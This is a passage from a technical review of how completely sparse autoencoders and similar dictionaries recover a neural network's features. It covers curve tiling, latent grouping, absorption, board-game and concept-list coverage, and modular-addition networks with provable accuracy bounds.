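A dictionary can therefore tile a common variable finely and still miss many rare ones. An auditor who plotted coverage of the curve would find it excellent, even though the dictionary had missed 97 million features it could have included.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Their strongest argument against it applies if real features vary in strength as well as position. When they trained SAEs on points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

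A likely explanation is that a narrow tile needs a high activation threshold, which gives the intended width at only one input strength. Suppose a latent responds within 15° of its preferred angle for points at a distance of 1. It never responds at a distance of 0.5, and at a distance of 2 it responds within about 61°. A fine tiling would therefore have gaps for weak inputs and too much overlap for strong ones.

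Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of fine tiling in real dictionaries. If many latents tile one curve, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. On a circle, for example, the cosine between neighbours exceeds 0.97 once there are 26 or more latents. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, few latents had such close neighbours, though some SAEs had between 10 and 100 of them. In the SAE the researchers examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents did not fire once across more than 250 million tokens.

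The evidence from InceptionV1 is less reassuring. A large share of the latents in an SAE trained on layer mixed3b had very close neighbours, although these may be duplicates.

α and β are also uncertain for real models. The firing rates of Gemma Scope latents suggest that α is between 0.5 and 0.7, but this assumes one latent per feature, which is in doubt. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34. The measured β was about 0.05 on spheres of six to eight dimensions with no variation in strength, which would be low enough to cause problems under most of these estimates of α.

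The mathematical model also assumes that no latent represents two features and that different features are orthogonal, but neither assumption is strictly true. As the dictionary grew, the number of character-count latents in Haiku stayed about the same, which is also evidence against endless subdivision.

### Grouping latents without labels

The year and weekday latents were fairly easy to find because Bhalla and colleagues already knew which variables to vary. For unknown variables, they tried to group latents by which ones fire together, much as Curto and Itskov did with place cells.

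Simple counts of joint firing can mislead. A latent that is nearly always on fires together with everything, and two latents may coincide only because a third tends to appear with both. To separate direct from indirect relationships, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets. It sets sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and gives each pattern of activity a probability

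p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number bᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together once the model has taken all the others into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. If it is zero, any link between them runs through other latents.

A strong coupling between two latents, whether positive or negative, suggests that they belong to the same family. Latents that capture a curve together should have positive couplings, and latents that each cover a separate stretch of it should have negative ones. The method therefore first groups strongly coupled latents, ignoring sign, and then checks that each group's activity lies in only a few dimensions.

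The signs can then help in choosing which check to run. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all the pairs in a group. A small group with an average near 1 indicates capture, a large group with an average near −1 indicates shattering, and a large group with an average in between indicates dilution. Researchers have to choose the cut-offs, and an ordinary tiling can have an intermediate average. For example, if eight latents tile a circle, and each has positive couplings to its two neighbours and negative couplings to the rest, then 8 pairs are positive and 20 are negative, so the average is −0.43.

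The researchers compared this method with four others on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure (how likely one latent is to fire when another does) separated the three families most clearly. The cosine between latents' directions failed to separate them, perhaps because latents that cover different parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions.

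The Ising method, applied to a whole SAE for Llama, recovered the families for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a family nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. This is encouraging because a tiling check on a known variable could not have found it.

The paper reports recovery for only three of the nine known quantities and doesn't say how often the method fails. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. Dilution mixes positive and negative couplings, which blurs the groups, and latents that respond to several things can link unrelated families. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same work from Goodfire, the company where most of the team is based, the researchers say they doubt that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach.

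It is also hard to detect that rare features exclude each other. Suppose two latents each fire on one token in 1,000. In 500 million tokens, they should coincide about 500 times by chance, so if they never do, they clearly exclude each other. But if each fires on one token in 100,000, the expected number of coincidences is only 0.05, so finding none is almost no evidence of exclusion. The method could still link rare latents that overlap, but it would struggle with a rare family whose members never fire together. A dictionary is also most likely to miss rare features.

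### One shape, many sets of tuning curves

The disagreement between SAEs reflects Kriegeskorte and Wei's point that rotating a population's response patterns changes the tuning curves but not the distances between the patterns. Many sets of tuning curves are therefore compatible with the same geometry, and we can't tell from the geometry alone which set the network has.

With narrow tuning, the responses trace a sharply bent curve that spreads over many dimensions, because distant stimuli activate entirely different units. With wide tuning, the responses to a circular variable stay close to a flat circle. If Llama stored each day of the week in a separate direction, at right angles to the others, the seven days would spread over six dimensions, but two or three are enough to show the weekday circle clearly. This suggests that the seven tiles aren't separate directions in the model itself,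 although it doesn't rule out smaller features that averaging over many sentences would hide.

When an SAE's latents tile a variable, the safest conclusion is that the activations contain enough information to distinguish the variable's values. Concluding that the model itself has a certain number of tiles requires other evidence, such as finding a later layer that reads one stretch of the curve separately from its neighbours.

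### Blocks in place of single latents

If the tiles depend on the SAE, one solution is to look for the whole curve instead. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, whose team overlaps heavily with Bhalla's, developed block-sparse featurizers for this purpose in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). An ordinary SAE rebuilds an activation from a few single directions, but a block-sparse featurizer uses a few groups of directions, called blocks. The coordinates within an active block can take any value, including negative ones.

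In the simplest version, the method measures the length of each block's activity,

√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_b²)

where b is the number of directions in a block. It keeps the k blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the rest to zero. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change this length, so the choice of axes doesn't affect which blocks are active. A circle can then occupy a single block, with the angle given by the position inside it.

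Fel and colleagues tested three versions on artificial mixtures of known shapes. The block that best matched each shape explained 93% to 97% of its variance, out of a possible 99%. A TopK SAE scored about 53%, even when it could use its best directions for each shape. The test suits the new method, though, because the researchers built the data by adding up a few low-dimensional shapes, the structure that block-sparse featurizers assume.

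Nobody knows the right answer for real activations, so the researchers measured how compactly each method could describe them. Block-sparse featurizers did better than SAEs on DINOv3, a vision model. Fel, Kowal and Byun's summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, reports that most of the concepts they found in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions rarely used more than about four. The researchers haven't shown that the same is true of language models.

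They also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. A single block contained a continuous representation of curve orientation, and both the original neurons and the latents that Gorton found in the gaps between them seem to capture parts of it. One part of the block varies once as a curve turns through 360°. Another varies twice, so it responds equally to curves that face opposite ways, which explains why some neurons respond to curves at two orientations 180° apart. Other parts vary even faster.

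If this is right, there may be no definite number of missing curve detectors. Ten neurons and a larger set of latents could both describe the same continuous range of orientations, and a gap between two neurons doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost information. This doesn't settle whether later layers use the block as a whole.

With blocks, an auditor looks for gaps in a block's curve instead of counting tiles within a family. A gap is a part of the curve that no activation reaches, which could mean that the network doesn't represent those values or that the test inputs didn't include them.

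Blocks might also reduce the crowding-out that Michaud and colleagues describe. One block can represent a whole circle, so adding dozens more directions for it gains much less, and the rest of the dictionary is available for rarer features. The saving depends on the block size. If blocks have four directions, a feature that needs only one still takes up four, and a dictionary of 32,768 directions has room for only 8,192 blocks. A rare feature can still be left without a block, and we can't detect that by examining the blocks the search found.

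## Boroughs, elements and board squares: concepts that can be listed

Inspecting a dictionary won't reveal that a rare feature has no latent, but comparing the dictionary with a list from outside the network can. London has 32 boroughs, the periodic table has 118 elements and a chessboard has 64 squares. If a model represents every member of such a list, a thorough search should find a latent for each one, and researchers can use the list to identify any that are missing. The list is less useful for predicting what a missing latent should look like. Boroughs don't lie along a scale as angles do, so researchers can't predict the tuning of one borough's latent from the latents for the other 31.

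### Boroughs and elements in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just have passed, but one with "such as" in place of "especially" would have failed.

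Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE, which had 34 million latents. Sonnet could name the roughly 13 others too, so it had not simply failed to learn about them.

Chemical elements showed a clearer pattern. Elements mentioned frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Templeton and colleagues then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all four, larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar across categories.

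That frequency depends on how many latents are in use. Many latents in the larger SAEs were "dead", meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents:

| Latents | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at just under |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
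| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. The researchers suggest this may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE's latents cover the most common concepts first, N latents cover concepts down to a frequency proportional to 1/N. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

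The threshold is approximate because the researchers measured frequency by searching for the concept's name as a separate word, which also counts the verb "lead" as the metal. The test for dead latents is also unreliable for rare concepts. A working latent that responds once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of staying inactive in a sample of 10 million, so some latents classed as dead may have been working.

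The rule still makes a gap easier to interpret. If the missing boroughs are the ones the text mentions least, the size of the dictionary is probably enough to explain the gap. But if the text mentions a missing borough ten times as often as the threshold requires, the gap probably has another cause.

Several latents may identify a borough together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State could together specify New York City. In principle, five latents that each respond to a different half of the boroughs could distinguish all 32, since five on-or-off responses have 32 combinations. A search for one latent per borough would then report 32 gaps.

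A larger dictionary doesn't spend all of its extra latents on missing concepts, either. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger SAEs may learn narrow combinations of concepts because this reduces the number of active latents. (Bhalla's and Michaud's work on curves describes a similar competition for latents.)

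### Every piece on every square

Board games offer a list of concepts that is complete by definition. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models received only lists of moves. Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, counting the two colours separately, which gives 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello also has 64 squares but only two kinds of disc, which gives 128.

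The researchers treated each latent as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. For each property, they measured the detector's precision P, the share of its detections that are right, and its recall R, the share of true cases that it detects. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Coverage is the best F1 score that any latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties:

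coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(zᵢ > t·mᵢ, g)

Here G is the set of properties, mᵢ is the maximum activation of latent i, the sum is over every property g in G, and the maximum is over all latents and thresholds. A score of 1 means every property has a perfect detector.

A second score, board reconstruction, lets latents work together. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent that detects a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece was on a square whenever any of its detectors was on, and calculated F1 for the whole board. They compared the SAEs with linear probes, each of which they trained to detect one property directly from the activations. As a control, they also trained SAEs on a copy of each model with random weights. These were the best scores:

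| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Probes can read almost everything on the list from the activations, so the low coverage comes from the SAEs. The reconstruction scores show that much of the apparently missing information is in the latents, spread over several of them.

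For example, suppose three latents each respond to a knight on f3, but in different arrangements of the surrounding pieces. Each detects a different third of the cases, with no false positives. Each has an F1 of 2 × 1 × ⅓ ÷ 1⅓, or 0.5, so the coverage for this property is only 0.5. Together they detect every case, so the property's reconstruction is perfect.

An average of 0.48 could mean that half the properties have excellent detectors and the rest have almost none, or that every property has a mediocre one. A completeness check therefore needs a separate score for each property. It also needs a baseline, because an uninformative latent can score well above zero on a common property. For example, a latent that is always on scores 0.46 for a property that is true 30% of the time.

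The list must also use the model's own variables. Early research on the Othello model looked for black and white discs, but later work found that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. If the positions tested included both players' turns, a perfect "my disc" latent would look like an unreliable detector of white discs. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only positions in which white was about to move.

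In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba tested eight types of SAE on the Othello model, five of them from Karvonen's collection. They chose SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, but reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A linear probe identified the contents of each square, including empty ones, with 99.4% accuracy. The choice of SAE alone can therefore determine whether the model seems to represent nearly the whole board or only part of it.

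The scoring can also create a gap. Cao and colleagues' evaluation leaves out detectors of empty squares but still divides by all 192 combinations of square and contents. A perfect SAE would therefore score 128/192, or 0.667, and an auditor who didn't know this would conclude that a third of the board was missing.

### A latent that skips "short"

Templeton's search counted a concept as present if a latent responded to it in one short phrase. It didn't test whether the latent responds every time the concept comes up. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues examined this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the 26 letters of the alphabet. They asked the language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the Gemma Scope latents that best matched each probe.

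Each letter had one or a few clear candidate latents. In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't respond to "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. A plot of the latent's response to a list of S words would have a gap at "short".

Another latent, 1085, responds to "short" and its variants. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth that of latent 6510. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues switched off each active latent in turn and measured the effect on the model's preference for the right letter. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, which almost disappeared when they removed the S component from its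 direction and repeated the test.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The latent for "short" has absorbed the fact that the word starts with S, so the hole in the general latent's tuning marks information stored elsewhere. An auditor could reveal this by measuring coverage along the probe's direction p, adding up the contributions of all latents:

Σ zᵢ (dᵢ·p)

This total stays roughly the same at "short", even though the best-known S latent contributes nothing.

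Absorption happens because of the penalty on activity. The word "short" starts with S, so an ideal dictionary would use two latents for it, one for the letter and one for the word. But a single latent that points along both directions rebuilds the activation just as well with less total activity, as in the earlier example of two curve neurons, so the letter latent can stay off.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they made feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside feature 0, present in 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0. It had no false positives, which gives an F1 of 0.89, and the list of four latents still looked complete.

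Absorption appeared in every SAE tested on a language model, and it was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore fill some gaps by adding latents for rarer concepts, but it can also open others when these more specific latents take over cases from general ones.

Their measure probably undercounts absorption. It requires the general latents to be completely inactive and one other latent to have a much larger effect than the rest, so it misses cases in which several latents jointly absorb the feature. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token and changing the original word has little effect.

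Ordinary splitting does less harm than absorption. In another dictionary, one latent responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those that start with a capital "L". Neither latent alone detects the letter well, but together they cover it, and the division is easy to understand. Chanin and colleagues identified such splits by training a probe on one latent, then on two, and so on, and checking whether each extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

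### Newer dictionaries

Some newer SAEs reduce absorption by changing the training objective. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation several times, first from a small part of its dictionary and then from larger parts that contain the smaller ones. Specialised latents outside the smallest part can't contribute to the first reconstruction, so training more strongly favours general latents that respond in every case. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an artificial test in which a standard SAE absorbed the general features, but a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents recovered them.

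*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models, found that Matryoshka SAEs separate features much better than other types but rebuild activations slightly less accurately. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same pattern in artificial data with a known list of features. In that data, the matching pursuit SAE rebuilt the activations best but matched the true features poorly. An SAE can therefore account for nearly all of the variance and still give a poor list of features.

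*C²R* (2026) adds a different constraint during training, and this led to less absorption and splitting than in TopK, BatchTopK and orthogonal SAEs. The comparison excluded Matryoshka SAEs because they reconstruct activations less accurately.

Small differences between these designs may not mean much. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that two of SAEBench's tests of how well latents separate concepts should not be used. On one setting, both gave lower scores as training went on. On several other tests, the best of four similar designs changed with the random seed. Chanin didn't audit the absorption test, which measures one particular failure rather than overall quality.

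*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2. It reports full absorption, in which the main latents are inactive, and a second measure that also counts partial absorption by up to three other latents. The second measure includes some cases that the original measure missed.

Two studies outside language show that incomplete lists are still common. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested representations from AlphaEarth, a model of the Earth's surface, against 159 known classes. Of these, 151 were each related to at least one coordinate of the original representation, while the SAEs covered between 111 and 146. A class counted as covered at a score of only 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50, so one coordinate could count for many classes without detecting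 any of them well. Each result also comes from a single training run. Even so, dividing a representation into sparse latents doesn't guarantee a more complete list.

The other study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), compared latents with labelled attributes of birds in photographs. No latent matched "purple underparts", which very few of the birds have. Groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents. For one type of SAE, the matching score peaked at 512 latents and then fell, so a larger dictionary can look less complete when the search is for single latents.

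### Why a member is missing

At least four different causes can leave a listed concept without a latent of its own, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | What the researcher would see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Too rare for the dictionary | Other concepts of similar frequency also lack latents | Train an SAE on text where the concept is common |
| Absorbed by another latent | A general latent is off and a more specific one is on | Remove the general direction from the specific latent and measure the effect |
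| Spread over several latents | No single latent detects the concept, but a group does | Compare a probe that uses one latent with a probe that uses several |
| Absent from the model | A probe on the activations fails too, and the model can't answer questions about the concept | Repeat the probe at other layers |

As Shi and colleagues point out, low coverage counts against an SAE only if the model represents the property. A probe on the activations is a sensible first check. If every example contains the word "Camden", though, a probe can succeed by detecting the word, even if the model doesn't represent the borough. Examples such as "the borough that contains the British Museum" are a better test. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Chanin's experiments with latent 1085 are stronger evidence than a probe alone.

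Sonnet's answers show that the missing London boroughs are represented somewhere in the model, though the middle layer may not represent each one separately. Templeton's frequency results make rarity the most likely explanation for the missing latents, but a borough could also be spread over several latents, or have a latent that ranked sixth or lower on the test phrase.

A concept may have no latent because it was too rare either in the SAE's training text or in Sonnet's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the two sets of text were very similar. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts in a particular field, and these could separate the two explanations. A researcher could train a new SAE on Sonnet's activations for text about London. If the missing boroughs then get latents, Sonnet already represented them and the original SAEs were trained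 on too few examples.

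## Networks trained on group arithmetic

Researchers train some small networks on tasks they understand completely, such as adding numbers on a clock face. They can then use mathematics to predict which neurons a family needs for the task, how a missing neuron should respond, and how its loss should affect the network's performance.

### Adding on a clock face

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. With p = 23, for example, 15 + 10 = 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one layer of 512 neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron adds two weights, one for each input number, and sets the total to zero if it is negative (a step called ReLU). It then raises or lowers the scores of the 23 possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

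After training, every neuron's weights followed cosine waves. Apart from scale, a neuron with inputs a and b receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

and its weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φ). The frequency w equals 2πk/p, where k is the number of times the wave repeats around the clock. The phase φ sets where the wave peaks. With p = 23 there are 11 distinct frequencies, and the network used all of them. Within each frequency, the phases covered the circle almost evenly, much as grid cells in one module cover every phase.

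### Why the phases have to cancel

The mathematics is easier if each neuron squares its total instead of applying ReLU. This is a reasonable substitute, because the trained network still got every answer right when He and colleagues switched it to squaring. A neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is then

cos(wc + 2φ) (cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))²

The two cosines in the bracket add up to 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Squaring this and multiplying out gives

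K [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

where K = cos²(w(a − b)/2). The first term peaks at the right answer, c = a + b, and doesn't depend on the phase. The other two are noise, and they do depend on it. If a frequency has N neurons with evenly spaced phases, their noise terms point in evenly spaced directions and cancel, which leaves

N K cos(w(a + b − c))

Three phases 120° apart are enough, but four phases 90° apart are not, because multiplying 90° by 4 gives a full turn, so the 4φ term is the same for all four neurons.

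The factor K remains, and when the network adds up all the frequencies, K produces "ghost" peaks at 2a and 2b. For p = 23 and two different inputs, the right answer still scores highest, at 5.25N, compared with 2.375N for each ghost and −0.5N for every other answer.

The ghosts disappear if each neuron has separate phases for its two inputs and those phases vary independently. The phases don't have to be evenly spaced. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, with independent random phases, a ReLU network's probability of answering correctly approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

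### What a missing phase costs

Suppose a network for p = 23 uses only the lowest frequency and has five neurons with phases 72° apart. It adds every pair correctly. If someone deletes the neuron with phase 0, the scores become

K [4 cos(w(a + b − c)) − 2 cos(wc) − cos(w(a + b + c))]

The signal has fallen from 5 to 4, and the noise that the deleted neuron used to cancel now remains. Of the 23 sums, the network still gets nine right (0 and 8 to 15) and the other 14 wrong. When the sum is 2, for instance, it answers 5. Every sum is equally common, so accuracy falls from 100% to 39%.

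Losing one neuron matters less in a larger group. For a group of N neurons, the leftover noise is at most 3/(N − 1) of the signal's peak. This is about 7% with 46 neurons per frequency, which is roughly the number in the 512-neuron network.

He and colleagues also measured the cost of wider gaps. They built networks with 128 neurons and all the frequencies, but let the phases fill only part of the circle. Averaging over an arc of L radians multiplies the larger noise term by |sin L / L|, which is the middle column here:

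| Arc that the phases fill | Noise left over | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 72° | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 144° | 0.23 | 0.0020 |
| 216° | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 288° | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 360° | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The losses are in the same order as the leftover noise, even where widening the arc from 216° to 288° surprisingly makes the network worse. If p is 23, as in their main experiments, random guessing would give a loss of 3.14, so the network with the narrowest arc does worse than chance. The theory also predicts the loss in the last row closely. With about 11.6 neurons per frequency, the right answer should lead each ghost by about 33, which implies a loss of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

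The formula also shows that some gaps are harmless. Since sin L is zero at 180°, phases that fill exactly half the circle cancel as completely as phases that fill all of it. Shifting a neuron's phase by 180° only reverses the sign of its total, and squaring removes the sign, so two neurons with phases 180° apart are duplicates. An auditor who plotted phases around the full circle could therefore find half of it empty even though no neurons were missing. With ReLU the two neurons aren't duplicates, because one responds when the total is positive and the other when it is negative.

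### Missing frequencies

When p is prime, each frequency's signal peaks only at the right answer, so one frequency is enough in principle. Removing the others shrinks the right answer's lead over the other answers but doesn't expose any noise.

The lead can get very small because of K. At the lowest frequency, K is about 0.005 when the inputs differ by 11, so the scores for all 23 answers are nearly equal. At the next frequency, K is about 0.98 for the same pairs. One frequency can therefore separate the answers for input pairs where another barely does. When He and colleagues kept all the phases but restricted the frequencies, always using 128 neurons, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight.

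The number of frequencies a trained network uses depends on its design. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on many different moduli. Networks with a single hidden layer and a separate input for each number learned all the frequencies. Networks with more layers, or with a learned encoding of the numbers, used only a few, and the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. Earlier work on small transformers had found between three and eight frequencies.

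McCracken and colleagues also proved that a few are enough. Suppose a network modulo n uses m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score, six of the 50 frequencies are enough for n = 100, and nine of the 5,000 for n = 10,000. (The formula leaves out K, so it is somewhat optimistic for networks in which K matters.)

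An auditor who finds six frequencies out of 50 therefore can't conclude that the search missed the other 44. But if the phases within any of the six were unevenly spread, that would be a strong sign that the search had missed neurons, because the network could hardly work so well without something to cancel the noise.

### Which frequencies training chooses

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the choice of frequencies varies from one random seed to the next, and researchers still discover it only after training. He et al. can partly explain it. In a network that starts with small random weights, every neuron begins as a mixture of all the frequencies, which then compete. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron tends to be the one that starts out strongest and whose output phase is already closest to double its input phase.

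The inputs can also restrict which frequencies a network learns. In one experiment in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the encoding of the numbers contained only three frequencies, and the network learned them one after another. Even a perfect search partway through training would find fewer than three.

The same team at Yale University extended the theory to other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo p is one example, and the ways of shuffling five objects are another. Mathematicians break a group down into irreducible representations, which turn its elements into matrices that multiply the same way the elements combine. For addition modulo p, these representations are essentially the frequencies.

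In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation and its mirror image. When order doesn't matter, as in addition, they also proved that the representations are equally common and the phases are uniformly distributed. This result assumes a very wide network whose neurons square their summed inputs, and which starts with small outputs and sees every pair during training.

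An auditor can use the theorem to calculate how many frequencies to expect without a neuron. If 30 neurons each settle on one of 11 frequencies at random, an average of 0.6 frequencies will have no neuron. With 512 neurons, the chance that any frequency has no neuron is practically zero. If an auditor found no neuron for some frequency in the 512-neuron network, it would mean that the search was incomplete or that the network didn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

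There is no such theorem yet for groups in which the order of operations matters. In an experiment on shuffles of four objects, He and colleagues found that networks learn representations with larger matrices more often, probably because these start out with more weight. But in earlier results for shuffles of five objects, networks learned the largest representation least often. The difference may come from the number of neurons each representation needs.

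### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied that larger group, the 120 possible shuffles of five objects. This gives 14,400 pairs to combine. They trained 100 networks, each with 128 ReLU neurons, on 40% as many examples as there are pairs.

They found that each network uses small sets of vectors that the shuffles permute. One representation has a set of five vectors, and the explanation predicts a neuron for every ordered pair, or 25 in total. Several neurons can share a pair if their contributions add up correctly. Another representation of the same size needs ten vectors and 100 neurons, which would explain why networks learn it less often. The largest representation needs 400 neurons, more than these networks have.

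Changing the input only rearranges the 25 pairs. In an ideal network that has all of them, the right answer therefore leads by the same margin for every input, so a single calculation covers all 14,400 cases. If one pair is missing, the position of the gap depends on the input, and this argument fails.

Wu and colleagues used the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each network. Their program builds the ideal network that the explanation describes and finds the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must also be right on every input where the margin is larger than this difference. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it would then be weak.

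The average guarantee was 50.4%, with about half the networks close to 100% and the other half close to zero. For the 55 networks that fitted the explanation, the average was 91.7%. The calculation took 0.75 seconds. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds and showed that the real average accuracy was 100%.

An earlier explanation did much worse. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that neurons sort shuffles into classes, such as all those that put a particular object in a particular place. A shuffle can be identified from enough of the classes it belongs to. When Wu and colleagues used this explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy, they got 0% for every network.

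Stander and colleagues altered their networks, for example by swapping the weights for the two inputs, and the results fitted their explanation. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't use the method Stander and colleagues proposed, because 53 is prime and the numbers don't divide into suitable classes, yet their accuracy and loss moved in the same directions. The original results were therefore poor evidence that the explanation was right or complete, although different results could have shown that it was wrong.

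### What a weak guarantee reveals

Unlike a tiling check, the accuracy guarantee doesn't require predicting which units should exist, because anything the explanation leaves out adds to the possible difference between the real and ideal networks. If the explanation leaves out too much, this possible difference exceeds the margin and the guarantee no longer holds.

This is how Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't understand nearly half of their networks. In some, neurons that should have shared one vector had different ones. In others, some predicted pairs of vectors had no neuron. These networks were still accurate, so something else made up for the gaps. Wu and colleagues suspect that the neurons approximate the full sum in some other way, much as a limited set of phases can still cancel most of the noise.

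The guarantee alone couldn't have located these gaps, and a guarantee of 0% doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Stander's observation about classes holds in all 100 networks, but it leaves many details of the weights unspecified, and the calculation has to assume the worst case for each. A better calculation might produce a stronger guarantee from the same explanation.

### Larger networks

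The explanation also failed on other small groups, for 48% of networks trained on shuffles of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even shuffles of five (the ones that an even number of swaps can produce). Missing pairs are more common in groups that need sets of vectors that are large relative to the group's size.

For larger models, the main obstacle is that someone has to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate the proof automatically from a crosscoder, the kind of dictionary in which researchers found the character-count latents. The idea is to calculate how far the dictionary's version of the activations can drift from the real ones, layer by layer:

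error after a layer ≤ (K′ × error before it) + new error

where K′ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If each layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful guarantees within single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from several latents affecting the same neuron at once. Penalizing this overlap during training raised the strongest latent's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. This tightens each step of the proof, but not enough to cover the whole model.

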